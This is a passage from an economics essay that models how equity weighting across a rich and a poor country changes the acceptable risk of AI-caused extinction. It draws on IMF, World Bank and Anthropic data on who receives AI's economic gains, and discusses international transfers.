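The $3,200 figure is so implausible because it requires an elasticity of 2.7 (bottom row), slightly above the highest estimate that Robinson and colleagues kept. With the two recommended elasticities, a year of life in Rich has only 1.3 to 1.5 times the utility of a year in Poor. There is little evidence from poor countries, so these ratios could easily be wrong, but they are a much better guide than 3 to 1, let alone 75 to 1.

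This repair makes the planner much more reckless, because the values of γ that treat poor people's survival sensibly also justify large risks to everyone's survival when the potential gain is large enough. In Jones's one-time gamble on 10% growth, the acceptable risk for Americans rises from 4.9% at γ = 2 to 17% at γ = 1.25 and 80% at γ = 0.83. With γ at 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

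However, γ need not be the same at every income. A planner could use 1.25 below $40,000 and 2 above it. The two utility curves meet smoothly at that point, because Jones's calibration gives both the same utility and the same marginal utility there. Americans would still accept only a 4.9% risk, while a year of life in Poor would have a utility of 4 instead of 2.

This function was invented to fit two facts, and there may be no independent evidence that curvature rises with income in this way. It also reduces the equity weight on a dollar in Poor from 25 to about 7.5. A planner who used it would value the survival of people in Poor more and their extra income less, and so would be less willing to risk their lives to make them richer.

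## How the acceptable risk depends on who receives the gains

An AI catastrophe would kill everyone in Rich and Poor, but the two countries may not share AI's gains equally. A global planner must weigh a risk to all five billion people against gains that may reach only some of them. Equity weights apply to both the losses and the gains, so they can make the planner either more or less cautious.

### The planner's rule

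Suppose an AI system would permanently raise each person's consumption by Δ dollars a year, with a different Δ in each country, and carries a one-time probability δ that everybody dies at once. If it works, a person's utility rises by about u′(c)·Δ a year. If it fails, they lose u(c) a year. With N people in each country, the planner accepts the system as long as

δ·ΣN·u(c) ≤ ΣN·u′(c)·Δ

Gains and losses last for the same number of years, so the length of the future and the discount rate cancel. (The rule ignores the chance that the catastrophe also destroys the gains, which hardly matters when both are small.) Dividing by the marginal utility of a person on the reference income converts utility into weighted dollars. The gain u′(c)·Δ becomes w·Δ, and the loss u(c) becomes w·V, where V is the value of survival, u(c)/u′(c). The acceptable risk is therefore

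δ* = ΣN·w·Δ / ΣN·w·V

The acceptable risk is the weighted gain divided by the weighted value of everyone's survival. The reference income scales both equally, so it cancels. Setting every weight w to one gives the unweighted version.

Suppose the AI adds $400 billion a year, about half a percent of the two countries' consumption. That is $400 per person if it all goes to Rich, or $100 per person if it all goes to Poor. With Jones's utility function at γ = 2, a year of survival is worth $240,000 per person in Rich and $3,200 in Poor. A year of survival for everyone in both countries is worth $252.8 trillion, so without weights the acceptable risk is 0.16%, whichever country gets the money.

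Weighting raises the value of survival in Poor from $12.8 trillion to $320 trillion, and the total to $560 trillion. If Rich receives the whole gain, the gain still counts as $400 billion, and the acceptable risk falls to 0.07%, less than half the unweighted figure. If Poor receives it, the gain counts as $10 trillion, and the acceptable risk rises to 1.8%, eleven times the unweighted figure.

### The break-even share

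At a break-even share between those two extremes, the weights don't change the acceptable risk. If Poor gets a share s of the dollars, weighting multiplies the gain by 1 + 24s and the value of survival by 560/252.8, or 2.2. The two multipliers are equal when s is 5%, which is about $20 billion, or $5 for each person in Poor. Equity weighting raises the acceptable risk if Poor gets more than that and lowers it if Poor gets less.

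A quicker way to find the break-even share is to use the unweighted values. Before weighting, Poor accounts for $12.8 trillion of the $252.8 trillion that everyone's survival is worth, or 5%. If Poor's share of the gains equals its share of the danger, measured in unweighted dollars, the weight increases the total gains and the total danger by the same proportion, so its size doesn't matter. *Benefit–cost analysis and distributional weights*, an overview of the subject, describes a planner who is more averse to inequality than diminishing marginal utility alone implies. In the two-country example, such a planner would have the same break-even share, but their answer would differ more from the unweighted one when Poor's share of the gains is above or below 5%.

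The closest published result is in *Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis* (Hahn and Muller, 2023). Its planner decides how much of a public good, such as clean air, to provide to groups that have different weights, benefit by different amounts and pay different shares of the cost. Hahn and Muller prove that weighting can raise or lower the best amount, depending on the weights, the benefits and who pays. Safety from AI is also a public good, and its cost is the income that people give up by doing without the AI. With two groups, the direction depends on how Poor's share of the benefits of safety compares with its share of the cost.

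The break-even share varies widely because economists disagree about the value of survival in Poor:

| Source of the value | Value of a year of life in Poor | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's utility function, γ = 2 | $3,200 | 5% |
| VSL with an income elasticity of 1.5 | $21,500 | 26% |
| Jones's utility function, γ = 1 | $35,100 | 37% |
| VSL proportional to income | $48,000 | 44% |

The break-even share changes between γ = 2 and γ = 1 because the value of survival in Poor rises elevenfold, which gives Poor a much larger part of the danger. The fall in the weight from 25 to 5 is not the cause. In the last row, people everywhere value a year of life at six times their consumption, and the break-even share is 44%, the same as Poor's share of consumption. An AI that raised everyone's consumption by the same small percentage would then have the same acceptable risk with or without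 weights.

Suppose a planner counts every life equally, so that a year of life is worth 6 units of utility in both countries, and γ is 2. The weighted value of everyone's survival is then $1,200 trillion, and Poor must receive more than 16% of the gains for the weighted acceptable risk to exceed the unweighted 0.16%. The unweighted figure still assumes that people in Poor would pay $3,200 for a year of life, as Jones's formula implies. If they get 6 units of utility from that year, they would pay $9,600, and the break-even share is 14%.

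Giving everyone the average dollar value of survival and then applying the weights would be the wrong way to reach equality, because it would count each death in Poor 25 times as heavily as a death in Rich. The break-even share would jump to 80%. Hahn and Muller show that when two groups are equal in size and the poorer one has the higher weight, using an average VSL calls for more protection than using each group's own VSL. They also find that poorer people may prefer the average VSL if they pay little of the cost. People in Poor who expected almost nothing from AI would be in that position, since caution would cost them very little.

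### Large gains

Equity weights are accurate only for small changes in consumption, so the small-gain rule fails for the large changes that make AI interesting. If consumption doubles in both countries and γ = 2, the rule gives an acceptable risk of 150%, which is impossible.

The planner has to add up utilities instead. At γ = 2, utility is 6 per person in Rich and 2 in Poor, so the total is 14 billion units a year. If consumption doubles only in Rich, utility there rises to 6.5 and the total to 14.5 billion. The acceptable risk is 1 − 14/14.5, or 3.4%. If consumption doubles in both countries, utility in Poor also rises, to 4.5, the total reaches 24.5 billion, and the acceptable risk is 43%.

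| Where consumption doubles | γ = 1 | γ = 1.25 | γ = 2 | γ = 2, every life equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich only | 2.9% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Poor only | 11% | 15% | 42% | 25% |
| Both | 13% | 17% | 43% | 26% |

Almost all of the acceptable risk comes from gains to Poor. Doubling consumption there costs $32 trillion a year, compared with $40 trillion in Rich, yet at γ = 2 it justifies twelve times as much risk. Because utility has a ceiling, even unlimited wealth for everyone in Rich would justify a risk of only 6.7%. Raising consumption in Poor to $40,000 per person, with no gains for Rich, would justify a risk of 53%.

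These figures assume that consumption would stay constant without AI. If both countries would grow by 2% a year anyway, as in Jones's one-time gamble, AI adds less. With γ = 2 and AI growth of 10% a year, a planner would accept a risk of 1.3% if only Rich grows faster, 21% if only Poor does, and 22% if both do. For the same growth, Jones's average American would accept 4.9%, and a hypothetical person with the two countries' average income would accept 14%. Neither single-person figure is close to the planner's in any of the three cases.

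Gains to the poorest people in Poor could have an even greater effect. Suppose that 40 million of them live on $800 a year, a tenth of the national average. At γ = 2, a dollar to one of them has a weight of 2,500. If they received just 1% of the $400 billion, or $100 each, their gains would count as $10 trillion under the small-gain rule, as much as if the entire $400 billion had gone to people living on $8,000 a year.

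Equity weights can let a few people with almost no income decide the result for everyone, which Hahn and Muller call the "dictator paradox". They tested this on a proposal for stricter limits on fine-particle air pollution in the United States, using γ = 1.4. The poorest 0.01% of households, about 24 of the 242,000 in their data, accounted for 66% of the weighted net benefits. Grouping households by income before applying the weights changed the total and could change its sign.

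The usual remedy is to cap the weights. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency, for example, treats households below the 5th percentile of income as if they were at the 5th percentile. A cap is easy to defend because, as Equitable Growth (2025) notes, researchers know little about the marginal utility of income at the extremes. But a cap also gives the poorest people less weight than their incomes would otherwise imply, and any cutoff is arbitrary. The problem doesn't arise in the two-country example because everyone in Poor has the same income, but a model with real incomes would have to deal with it.

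### When AI makes Poor poorer

In the cases so far, Poor has either gained or stayed the same. AI could also reduce incomes there, for instance by replacing work that people in Poor do for customers in Rich.

At γ = 2, if Rich gains $400 billion a year, a loss of only $16 billion in Poor, or $4 per person, reduces the weighted gain to zero. If the loss is any larger, the weighted gain is negative, and the planner should reject the AI even if it is perfectly safe. Without weights, a $16 billion loss leaves a net gain of $384 billion, enough to justify a 0.15% risk of extinction. At γ = 1, the loss in Poor would have to reach $80 billion to cancel Rich's gain.

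At γ = 2, a 2.4% fall in consumption in Poor cancels the benefit of doubling consumption in Rich. If consumption in Poor falls by 5%, no increase in Rich can make up for it, because people in Rich can gain at most one more unit of utility, which is less than people in Poor lose.

This doesn't mean the world should do without the AI. In the first case, Rich could pay Poor $16 billion, or 4% of its gain, and nobody in Poor would lose. Chen shows how cheap such transfers could be within one economy. In one scenario, a sudden leap in AI multiplies total consumption by ten but halves what the typical household consumes. A 30% tax on the AI owners' consumption, with more than a quarter of the proceeds wasted, would leave the household with 3.5 times what it started with. The scenario is invented, but it illustrates how even a very wasteful transfer can compensate the losers when the total grows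 tenfold. The planner's calculation depends on whether someone will make the transfer.

### Medicine in the same unit as the danger

Jones points out that gains in life expectancy are in the same units as the risk of extinction. That matters even more for Poor, because dollars are such a bad measure of the value of survival there.

Suppose AI medicine would save one person in a thousand in Poor, or 4 million people, who would otherwise die now and will instead live as long as anyone else. Unweighted, at γ = 2, that justifies a risk of only 0.005%, because the formula puts such a low dollar value on survival in Poor. Equity weights raise the acceptable risk to 0.057%. If the planner counts every life equally, it is 0.08%, the risk at which expected deaths among all five billion people equal the 4 million lives saved. This last figure doesn't depend on γ or the equity weights, because the calculation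 only compares lives saved with lives lost.

Larger improvements can justify much larger risks. In Jones's dynamic model with γ = 2, the acceptable risk is 24% if mortality halves in Poor alone and nobody gets extra growth, compared with 1.3% if Rich alone gets ten percent growth. Part of the 24% comes from population growth, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed while people live longer. To address this, he gives a simpler example with a constant number of births each year, in which doubling life expectancy still justifies a risk of up to 50% if the planner doesn't discount the future.

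*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes a related argument for launching sooner if the planner gives priority to the worse off, who have "less to lose and more to gain". Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. People in poor countries are younger on average, which narrows the gap in remaining years of life but doesn't close it, so they have more reason to want new medicine soon.

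But this argument holds only if the medicine reaches people in Poor. The working paper sets aside the possibility that the countries leading AI development benefit more than others. If only people in Rich got the rise from 40 to 1,400 remaining years in its simple model, a planner who added up years of life would still accept an 87% risk of killing everybody. The four billion people in Poor would face that risk and get nothing in return, but the gains to the other fifth of the population would be large enough to raise the total. Diminishing returns to consumption usually keep a planner from accepting so much risk for the sake of people who are already well off, but a plain sum of years of life has no such limit.

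### Large risks in the name of the poor

A planner who uses equity weights may accept a 43% chance of extinction to double consumption in both countries. Many people would reject the method for this reason. It allows someone to impose an enormous risk on everyone by citing the needs of people who never asked for that risk.

The objection doesn't apply when Rich receives the gains, because the weights then make the planner more cautious. It has force when Poor benefits. For a doubling of their own consumption at γ = 2, people in Rich would accept a 7.7% risk and people in Poor 56%. The planner's 43% is an average of the two, with Poor counting for more because it has four times as many people. Such an average exposes one group to more risk than its members would choose, unless both groups would choose the same risk. If only Poor benefits, people in Rich have no reason to accept any risk.

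People in Poor would accept a risk even higher than 43% according to the formula, but that doesn't mean they have consented to it, as defenders of the planner might argue. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is, misjudge what is good for them or care about their grandchildren. These are reasons to be careful with polls and not to assume that four billion people have agreed to the risk. In practice the decision may rest with neither country's public. Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person does.

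Requiring everyone's actual consent would go too far the other way. It would limit the risk to 7.7% when both countries' consumption doubles and to zero when only one country gains, so Rich could veto anything that helped only Poor. Societies don't demand unanimity before they build airports or power stations.

A more reasonable standard is consent with compensation. Suppose the $400 billion gain all goes to Poor. Each person in Rich would want about $4,300 a year to accept a risk of 1.8%, the weighted limit. That totals $4.3 trillion, far more than Poor's entire gain. The winners could compensate the losers, as the Kaldor–Hicks test requires, only up to a risk of 0.16%, whichever country gains. This is the unweighted limit. If Rich gets the gains, it would have to pay each person in Poor about $5 a year at that limit, which adds up to the break-even share of 5%.

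So equity weighting allows risks between 0.16% and 1.8% that the people of Poor could never pay the people of Rich to accept. An advocate of the weights will answer that this proves little, since only poverty prevents Poor from paying. That answer is good when the losses are financial, but less convincing when a billion people who gain nothing face a chance of death. However, passing the Kaldor–Hicks test implies consent only if the winners actually compensate the losers. If Rich keeps its gains, the 0.16% limit exposes people in Poor to a risk they have no reason to accept, and the weighted limit of 0.07% protects them better.

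Doubt about γ weakens the planner's case further. For a single American, raising γ from 1 to 2 lowers the acceptable risk for doubling consumption from 10% to 7.7%. With Poor in the model, the same change raises the acceptable risk for a doubling in both countries from 13% to 43%. A higher γ makes the extra consumption in Poor more valuable and, because of the formula's shape, makes survival there less valuable. Counting every life equally removes the second effect and lowers the 43% to 26%. Much of the alarming result therefore comes from the formula's low value for lives in Poor, which the evidence on willingness to pay doesn't support.

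The same problem affects small gains. If people in Poor really value a year of life at $48,000, each would accept only a 0.2% risk for an extra $100 a year. A planner who used $3,200 instead and allowed a 1.8% risk would believe this helped them, but would be exposing them to almost nine times as much danger as they would choose.

When γ is uncertain, averaging over its possible values makes the acceptable risk depend on the reference income, which made no difference when γ was known. If γ is equally likely to be 1 or 2 and Poor receives the $400 billion, averaging the weighted gains and losses gives an acceptable risk of 0.8% with Rich's income as the reference and 0.4% with Poor's. Hahn and Muller note that a planner who is unsure of the weights should still maximise expected net benefits if certain quantities are independent. Those quantities are not independent here, because γ sets both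 the weight and the value of survival.

Uncertainty about who will benefit can matter as much as uncertainty about γ. *From Benefit-Cost Analysis to Social Welfare* says that analysts rarely use weights in practice partly because they would need to know who gains and who loses. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, it is clear who bears the risk, but planners still have to forecast who will receive the gains, and a developer who wants approval has an incentive to promise that they will reach the poor. Suppose a planner at γ = 2 expects Poor to receive half of the $400 billion and therefore accepts a 0.93% risk. If Poor actually receives 5% of the gains, the planner should have accepted only a 0.16% risk.

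## Where AI's gains are going, by country

To compare AI's gains with a break-even share, we need to know what fraction of the dollars will reach poor countries. Few studies report that. Most report how many people use AI, or by what percentage it could raise each country's GDP. Suppose AI raises consumption by 5% in Rich and 3% in Poor, so that each person gains $2,000 a year in Rich and $240 in Poor. Poor gets only 32% of the dollars, although it has four-fifths of the people and its percentage gain is more than half of Rich's.

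Adoption rates are an even worse measure of dollar gains, because a student who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem and a programmer who saves three hours a day each count as one user.

### Projections from economic models

The most useful projection comes from economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, begin with earlier simulations of generative AI, which imply that it would raise US productivity over ten years by 1.5% in a low case and 4.3% in a high one. They adjust that gain for each region using three factors:

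- Exposure is the share of jobs that AI could substantially affect. It reaches 60% in advanced economies and averages 26% in low-income countries.
- Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Advanced economies score more than twice as high as low-income countries.
- Access is whether a region can get the technology at all. The baseline assumes that every region can.

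The factors multiply, so a region with the same exposure as the United States but half the preparedness gets half the productivity gain. Cerutti and colleagues then put these gains into a model of trade, investment and monetary policy. In the high case, world GDP after ten years is about 4% higher than it would otherwise have been.

The last column shows each region's approximate dollar share, calculated by multiplying its reported percentage by its reported share of world GDP.

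| Region | Share of world GDP | GDP gain after ten years | Share of dollar gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 5.4% | 32% |
| EU and Switzerland | 18% | 4.4% | 19% |
| Other advanced economies | 17% | 4.7% | 19% |
| China | 17% | 3.5% | 14% |
| Other emerging economies | 16% | 3.1% | 11% |
| Low-income countries | 1.5% | 2.7% | 1% |
| Rest of the world | 5.5% | 2.2% | 3% |

Advanced economies get about 71% of the dollar gains, China 14% and everyone else 15%. In the low case, the shares are almost the same, but the gains are about a third as large.

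In another scenario, poorer countries other than China have trouble getting advanced chips and data, perhaps because of export restrictions. This halves their productivity gains and reduces their share of the dollars to about 11%. Raising every poorer country's preparedness to the best level among its peers narrows the gap with rich countries but doesn't close it.

These are shares of GDP, which measures where production takes place rather than who receives the income, so they are not quite what a planner wants. If an American company owns a factory in Vietnam and AI makes the factory more productive, the extra profit counts as Vietnamese GDP but belongs to shareholders elsewhere. The model also leaves out unemployment, and Cerutti and colleagues describe their results as scenarios, not forecasts.

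Other models give mostly similar results. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, finds that advanced economies will probably gain more in the short run because they have larger knowledge-based industries and better infrastructure, regulation and skills. In *AI meets trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues estimate that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to real income growth per person over the next decade, or between 1% and 10% in total. Their study covers only the OECD and G20 economies, so it omits most of the world's poorest countries.

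The gap may also open before poor countries gain anything. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, find that better-prepared economies adopt AI early and grow faster immediately, while poorer ones adopt it late and first face a higher cost of capital. A poor country could therefore pay more to borrow for roads and power stations years before AI makes its workers more productive. In their model, the divergence is temporary but may last a long time.

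The United Nations Development Programme raises a similar worry in its report *The Next Great Divergence*. The UN Innovation Network's summary of the report puts AI readiness in Asia and the Pacific above 70% in advanced economies and below 20% in fragile states. This gap is a reason to expect unequal gains, but it doesn't measure them. Most of these studies rely on similar measures of exposure to AI and readiness for it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

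The World Bank is more hopeful. In *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), it claims that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions. The full study, *World Development Report 2026* (2026), projects much smaller productivity gains in developing economies than in advanced ones if exposure and adoption stay at current levels.

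### Who uses AI now

As of April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries, according to Rediff's *World Bank* (2026), a news article on the same study.

These figures understate the gap because many people in poor countries don't use the internet. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*, a blog post based on data from 2023 and 2024, puts internet access at 93% in high-income countries and 27% in low-income ones. Combining the two sources suggests that about 23% of people in high-income countries and 0.2% in low-income countries use ChatGPT.

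Anthropic's Economic Index samples how people use its Claude models. In September 2025 it compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. The ratio was 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria.

The gap in AI adoption between rich and poor countries may be smaller among firms than among individuals. The World Bank reports that adoption among firms in developing countries has risen sharply to match the American rate. But it also finds that developing countries still lag in adoption more broadly, and that the gaps are wider for more complex uses of AI. A firm that translates its emails with a chatbot counts as an adopter, but it gains much less than one that reorganises production around AI.

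### The value of time saved

Fan and Nguyen (2026) convert AI usage into dollars in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper, using Anthropic's samples of about one million conversations each. Anthropic's software matches each conversation to a task in a particular occupation, and Claude estimates how long that task takes with and without AI. Modifying existing software, for example, takes a person 3.54 hours alone and 0.30 hours with AI, a saving of 3.24 hours, compared with 0.29 hours saved when answering a customer's question.

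Fan and Nguyen multiply the hours Claude saves by local wages in the relevant occupation, then scale the total up to all AI platforms. For 86 countries in February 2026, the time saved was worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of their combined GDP. The share was 4.2% in high-income countries, about 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income countries.

High-income countries therefore had 96% of the total. The other countries in the sample had 4%, or a little over $100 billion, although they produced about 22% of its GDP.

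The $2.7 trillion estimate is very uncertain. Fan and Nguyen get between $1.6 trillion and $6.1 trillion under other assumptions about how many conversations people have and how large Claude's market share is. These assumptions change every country's figure by the same proportion, so they don't affect the 4%. Valuing time at local wages reduces poor countries' share, but it is the right method for an unweighted dollar share, since any equity weights are applied afterwards.

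Two other problems do affect the 4% figure. First, Claude's users may not be typical. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, according to Rediff, so a study of ChatGPT might find a less lopsided split. Second, Anthropic doesn't operate in China, so China is missing from the data. If AI saved time worth 0.6% of GDP in China, as in other middle-income countries, including China would raise the share outside high-income countries from 4% to about 8%. If China benefited as much as high-income countries do, the share would be about 27%.

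Within poor countries, most of the gains go to people who are already relatively well paid. Fan and Nguyen measure this with an index that is zero when AI's benefits are spread across occupations in proportion to employment and approaches one when the best-paid occupations get nearly all of them. The index is 0.49 in the United States, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania, where professionals make up fewer than 5% of workers.

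This matters for equity weighting because the planner in the example treats everyone in Poor as consuming $8,000. At γ = 2, a dollar to someone at that level has a weight of 25, while a dollar to a professional in Poor who consumes $24,000 has a weight of only 2.8. If most of Poor's gains went to such professionals, the planner would overvalue those gains by using the country's average consumption.

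The index probably overstates concentration in countries with little data, because Anthropic withholds counts of rare tasks for privacy. Measured concentration fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 over the next three months.

### Profits and cheaper services

Companies that sell AI, computing power or chips pass their profits to shareholders and pay taxes mainly where they operate. A poor country gets little of this money unless these companies operate there or its citizens own shares in them. The World Bank finds that only a few economies can build the most advanced chips, data centres and models, and that the largest American cloud companies plan to spend more than the GDP of many countries. According to The Tribune's *Developing nations should adapt AI locally, avoid costly systems built from scratch*, a news report on the World Bank's study, the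 leading companies are mainly in the United States and China.

Developing countries sell some of AI's inputs, including minerals for chips. The World Bank reports that their exports and start-ups in the AI supply chain are growing, but only a few firms capture much of the value. So without some policy to share AI profits, poor countries are unlikely to gain much from them.

At present, though, profits may be a small part of the total gain. Fan and Nguyen roughly estimate that businesses using Claude through Anthropic's programming interface save labour worth $1.14 trillion a year. They attribute about $10.5 billion of revenue to that use, less than 1% of the savings. Even if the savings were a tenth as large, Anthropic would collect less than a tenth of the value its customers get, and its profit would be smaller still. If this is even roughly right, how the gains are split between countries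 currently depends more on where people use AI than on where its developers are.

Users keep so much of the value because AI services are cheap, and this can benefit poor countries without any special policy. A small exporter in Ghana can use a chatbot for some of the work of a lawyer, a translator and a programmer. She saves the difference in price, or gets help she could not otherwise afford. globaldevpod's *Can AI do in a decade what might otherwise take a century?*, an interview with the World Bank study's director, contrasts AI's rapid spread with that of earlier technologies. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach developing countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20.

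Cerutti and colleagues point to two reasons for optimism. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly built an advanced model at far lower cost than its competitors, and Kenya's mobile payment system, M-Pesa, spread financial services to people who had never had a bank branch nearby. But cheap services could become harder to get. The World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open for others to adapt has fallen steadily since 2020.

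In the models, poorer countries may also benefit through exchange rates. Cerutti and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity in services that rarely cross borders, such as health care and education, more in the United States than in other countries. The prices of those services fall, and the dollar loses value against poorer countries' currencies. Imports from America then become cheaper for those countries, but their exporters face tougher competition. Cerutti and colleagues expect the dollar to fall only modestly, so this probably doesn't change the dollar shares much.

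### Wages and lost export work

AI could also take income away from poor countries. Suppose a company in Rich pays someone in Poor $8,000 a year to answer customers' questions. An AI system then does the job for $1,000, and the worker finds other work at $5,000. The company gains $7,000 and the worker loses $3,000. Total income rises by $4,000, but Poor's share of that gain is minus 75%.

The loss can spread beyond the workers who are replaced. Those workers compete for other jobs, which may lower wages, and their country earns less foreign currency to pay for imports. As Ruan (2026) explains in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 2019 that the effects of worker-replacing AI on wages, unemployment and inequality depend on how easily machines substitute for people and how governments respond.

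The Center for Global Development worries most about countries that hoped to grow by exporting. Call centres and IT services have brought jobs to India and the Philippines, and automation could remove the advantage of low wages. Its blog post also cites estimates that automation could eliminate up to 60% of jobs in Bangladesh's garment industry by 2030. These estimates are forecasts and include robotics, so they aren't evidence of what AI has done so far.

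Current evidence is more reassuring. The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. Most people in poor countries do manual work, which chatbots can't do. The Bank expects AI to make workers substantially more productive in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, not far below the 18.7% in rich ones.

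The World Bank also finds that ChatGPT has displaced workers much more in high-income countries than in low- and middle-income ones. Employment in the sectors most exposed to AI has grown in developing countries. But it finds that generative AI is already changing jobs in South Asia, especially at firms with strong links to the world economy. Export workers can therefore lose out even when national averages look healthy.

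### Health and education

Poor countries have the most to gain from AI that does some of the work of scarce doctors, teachers and farm advisers. A system that reads medical scans may save a radiologist some time in a rich country, but it may give patients their only chance of a diagnosis in a district with no radiologist.

Some examples are promising. The Tribune reports that AI-supported weather forecasts reached more than 30 million Indian farmers, and that in Bangladesh, medical imaging with AI raised the number of people screened each day for a complication of diabetes by 39.5%. The World Bank finds that AI tutoring has improved learning in several countries.

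There is little evidence on how AI affects people's health. According to the World Bank, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Screening more people helps only if a clinic can treat those found to be ill. Nobody yet knows how many lives these tools save in poor countries, so a planner can't compare that number with deaths in a catastrophe.

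Some of these benefits need little help from governments. The World Bank describes inexpensive "small AI" tools that work by text message or voice call on a basic phone. Anyone with an internet connection can also ask a chatbot about their symptoms. But the largest examples depend on public services, and nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity.

Dollar shares leave out much of the value of health and education. A year of life gained in a poor country doesn't appear in GDP, and an hour saved for a badly paid nurse is valued at her low wage. Poor countries' share of AI's benefits could therefore be larger than their share of the dollar gains.

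### The range of dollar shares

The table lists the available dollar shares, all of which are approximate. In the last row, the figures that include China depend on the two assumptions described earlier about China's use of AI.

| Evidence | Poorer countries other than China | Poorer countries including China |
|---|---|---|
| Cerutti and colleagues, baseline | 15% | 29% |
| Cerutti and colleagues, limited access | 11% | 25% |
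| Fan and Nguyen, time saved now | 3–4% | 8–27% |

The sources therefore support a range of about 3% to 15% without China, and 8% to 29% with it. The lower figures are for current use and the higher ones are for a possible world ten years from now, so part of the gap may reflect how long AI takes to spread.

These shares can't be applied directly to Rich and Poor, because the real groups of countries differ from them in size and income. It is better to carry over the ratio of percentage gains. In the IMF model, the percentage gain for poorer countries other than China is a little under 60% of the gain for advanced economies, so Poor would get about 32% of the dollars. In Fan and Nguyen's data, the percentage gain for middle-income countries is only a seventh of the gain for high-income ones, so Poor would get about 10%.

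With better-supported values for survival in Poor, the break-even share is between 26% and 44%. The 10% share is below that range, and the 32% share is in its lower half. Both are well above the 5% break-even share from Jones's formula at γ = 2, but that formula puts an implausibly low value on survival in Poor. On current evidence, equity weights are more likely to lower the acceptable risk than to raise it, though gains in health could reverse this.

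### Beyond the data

All this evidence concerns much smaller changes than in Jones's model. If AI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, consumption after ten years would be 113% higher than without it. The high case in the IMF model is a gain of about 4%.

Anthropic's scenarios for the United States fall between the two. Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* reports that in the middle scenario, AI performs half of all knowledge work by 2030 and US GDP is 8.3% higher than without AI. In the extreme scenario, GDP reaches $44.4 trillion, which works out to about 32% higher than without AI. These scenarios cover only the American economy, so they don't show how the gains would be divided between countries.

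I don't think the current shares are a good guide to such large changes. If AI and robots could do most work, wages would no longer be people's main source of income, and ownership would matter far more. Poor's share could then fall to almost nothing, or below zero if Poor lost its exports. But if the same machines were cheap enough for everyone to use, poor countries might catch up, since they have the most unmet need for doctors, engineers and teachers. Equal percentage growth would give Poor 44% of the gains, and faster growth there would give it more.

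The World Bank says the size of AI's effects will depend on how quickly it is adopted and whether it learns to do manual work. Most workers in poor countries do manual work, which currently protects them from being replaced by AI but also limits how much AI can help them.

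## Equity weights when there are no transfers between countries

If poor countries are likely to receive only a small share of AI's gains, an obvious remedy is to send them some of the money. Many economists think this is also the right way to handle inequality in cost-benefit analysis. They would choose projects by adding up dollars without equity weights, then let governments redistribute the proceeds.

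### Choosing by dollars and redistributing by transfers

Suppose Rich and Poor have to choose between two equally safe AI systems. One would add $400 billion a year to incomes in Rich only, and the other would add $100 billion a year to incomes in Poor only. At γ = 1, a dollar in Poor has a weight of 5, so the $100 billion counts as $500 billion and the planner chooses the system that helps Poor.

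But both countries would be better off if they chose the system that helps Rich and Rich then sent Poor $150 billion a year. Compared with the planner's equity-weighted choice, Poor would have $50 billion more and Rich would have $250 billion more.

This argument is valid, but it relies on three premises:

- The project with the larger unweighted total leaves more money to share.
- The winners can get money to the losers without too much of it disappearing on the way.
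- Somebody will make the winners pay.

*Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change* (Bressler and Heal, 2022) reviews the debate over such arguments within countries and concludes that they fail for climate change.

It is roughly right that a larger total leaves more to share, but paying compensation changes prices, so the winners may end up worse off than without the policy. The total also has to be measured in money that people can hand over. Economists often adjust incomes for local prices, and in Bressler and Heal's example, a policy that brings Germany €1 million costs the Congo €1.5 million on that basis, so the loss seems to exceed the gain. At market exchange rates, the Congo loses only €0.83 million, which Germany could cover and still come out ahead.

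Getting money to the losers is harder between countries than within one, where a tax office already knows people's incomes. In the example, Rich could send Poor its $400 billion, lose up to three-quarters of it in transit, and still match the $100 billion that Poor would have received from the other system. In the education-aid projects that Del Campo and colleagues examined, an average of 79% of the money went missing. At that rate, Poor would receive only $84 billion of the $400 billion.

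The premise that somebody will make the winners pay is the one that clearly fails, because there is no world government to tax Rich for the benefit of Poor. Rich countries do give aid, but usually less than 1% of their national income. If Rich gave 0.5% of its consumption, each person in Poor would get $50 a year. Bringing everyone to the average of $14,400 would take $25.6 trillion a year, 128 times as much as that aid.

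Climate policy has a formal promise of money in Article 9 of the Paris Agreement, but Zito Guerriero and colleagues doubt that the payments will ever be large enough to justify ignoring equity weights. There appears to be no equivalent treaty for AI.

Some defenders of unweighted dollars accept that the winners from any one project may not compensate the losers, but argue that different people win and lose each time, so everybody gains in the long run. Critics reply that unweighted dollars favour the rich every time, because the rich can pay more for what they want. The defenders' argument is even weaker for AI, because advanced economies would get about 71% of the dollar gains in the IMF's projection, and after an extinction there would be no later projects to make up for the loss.

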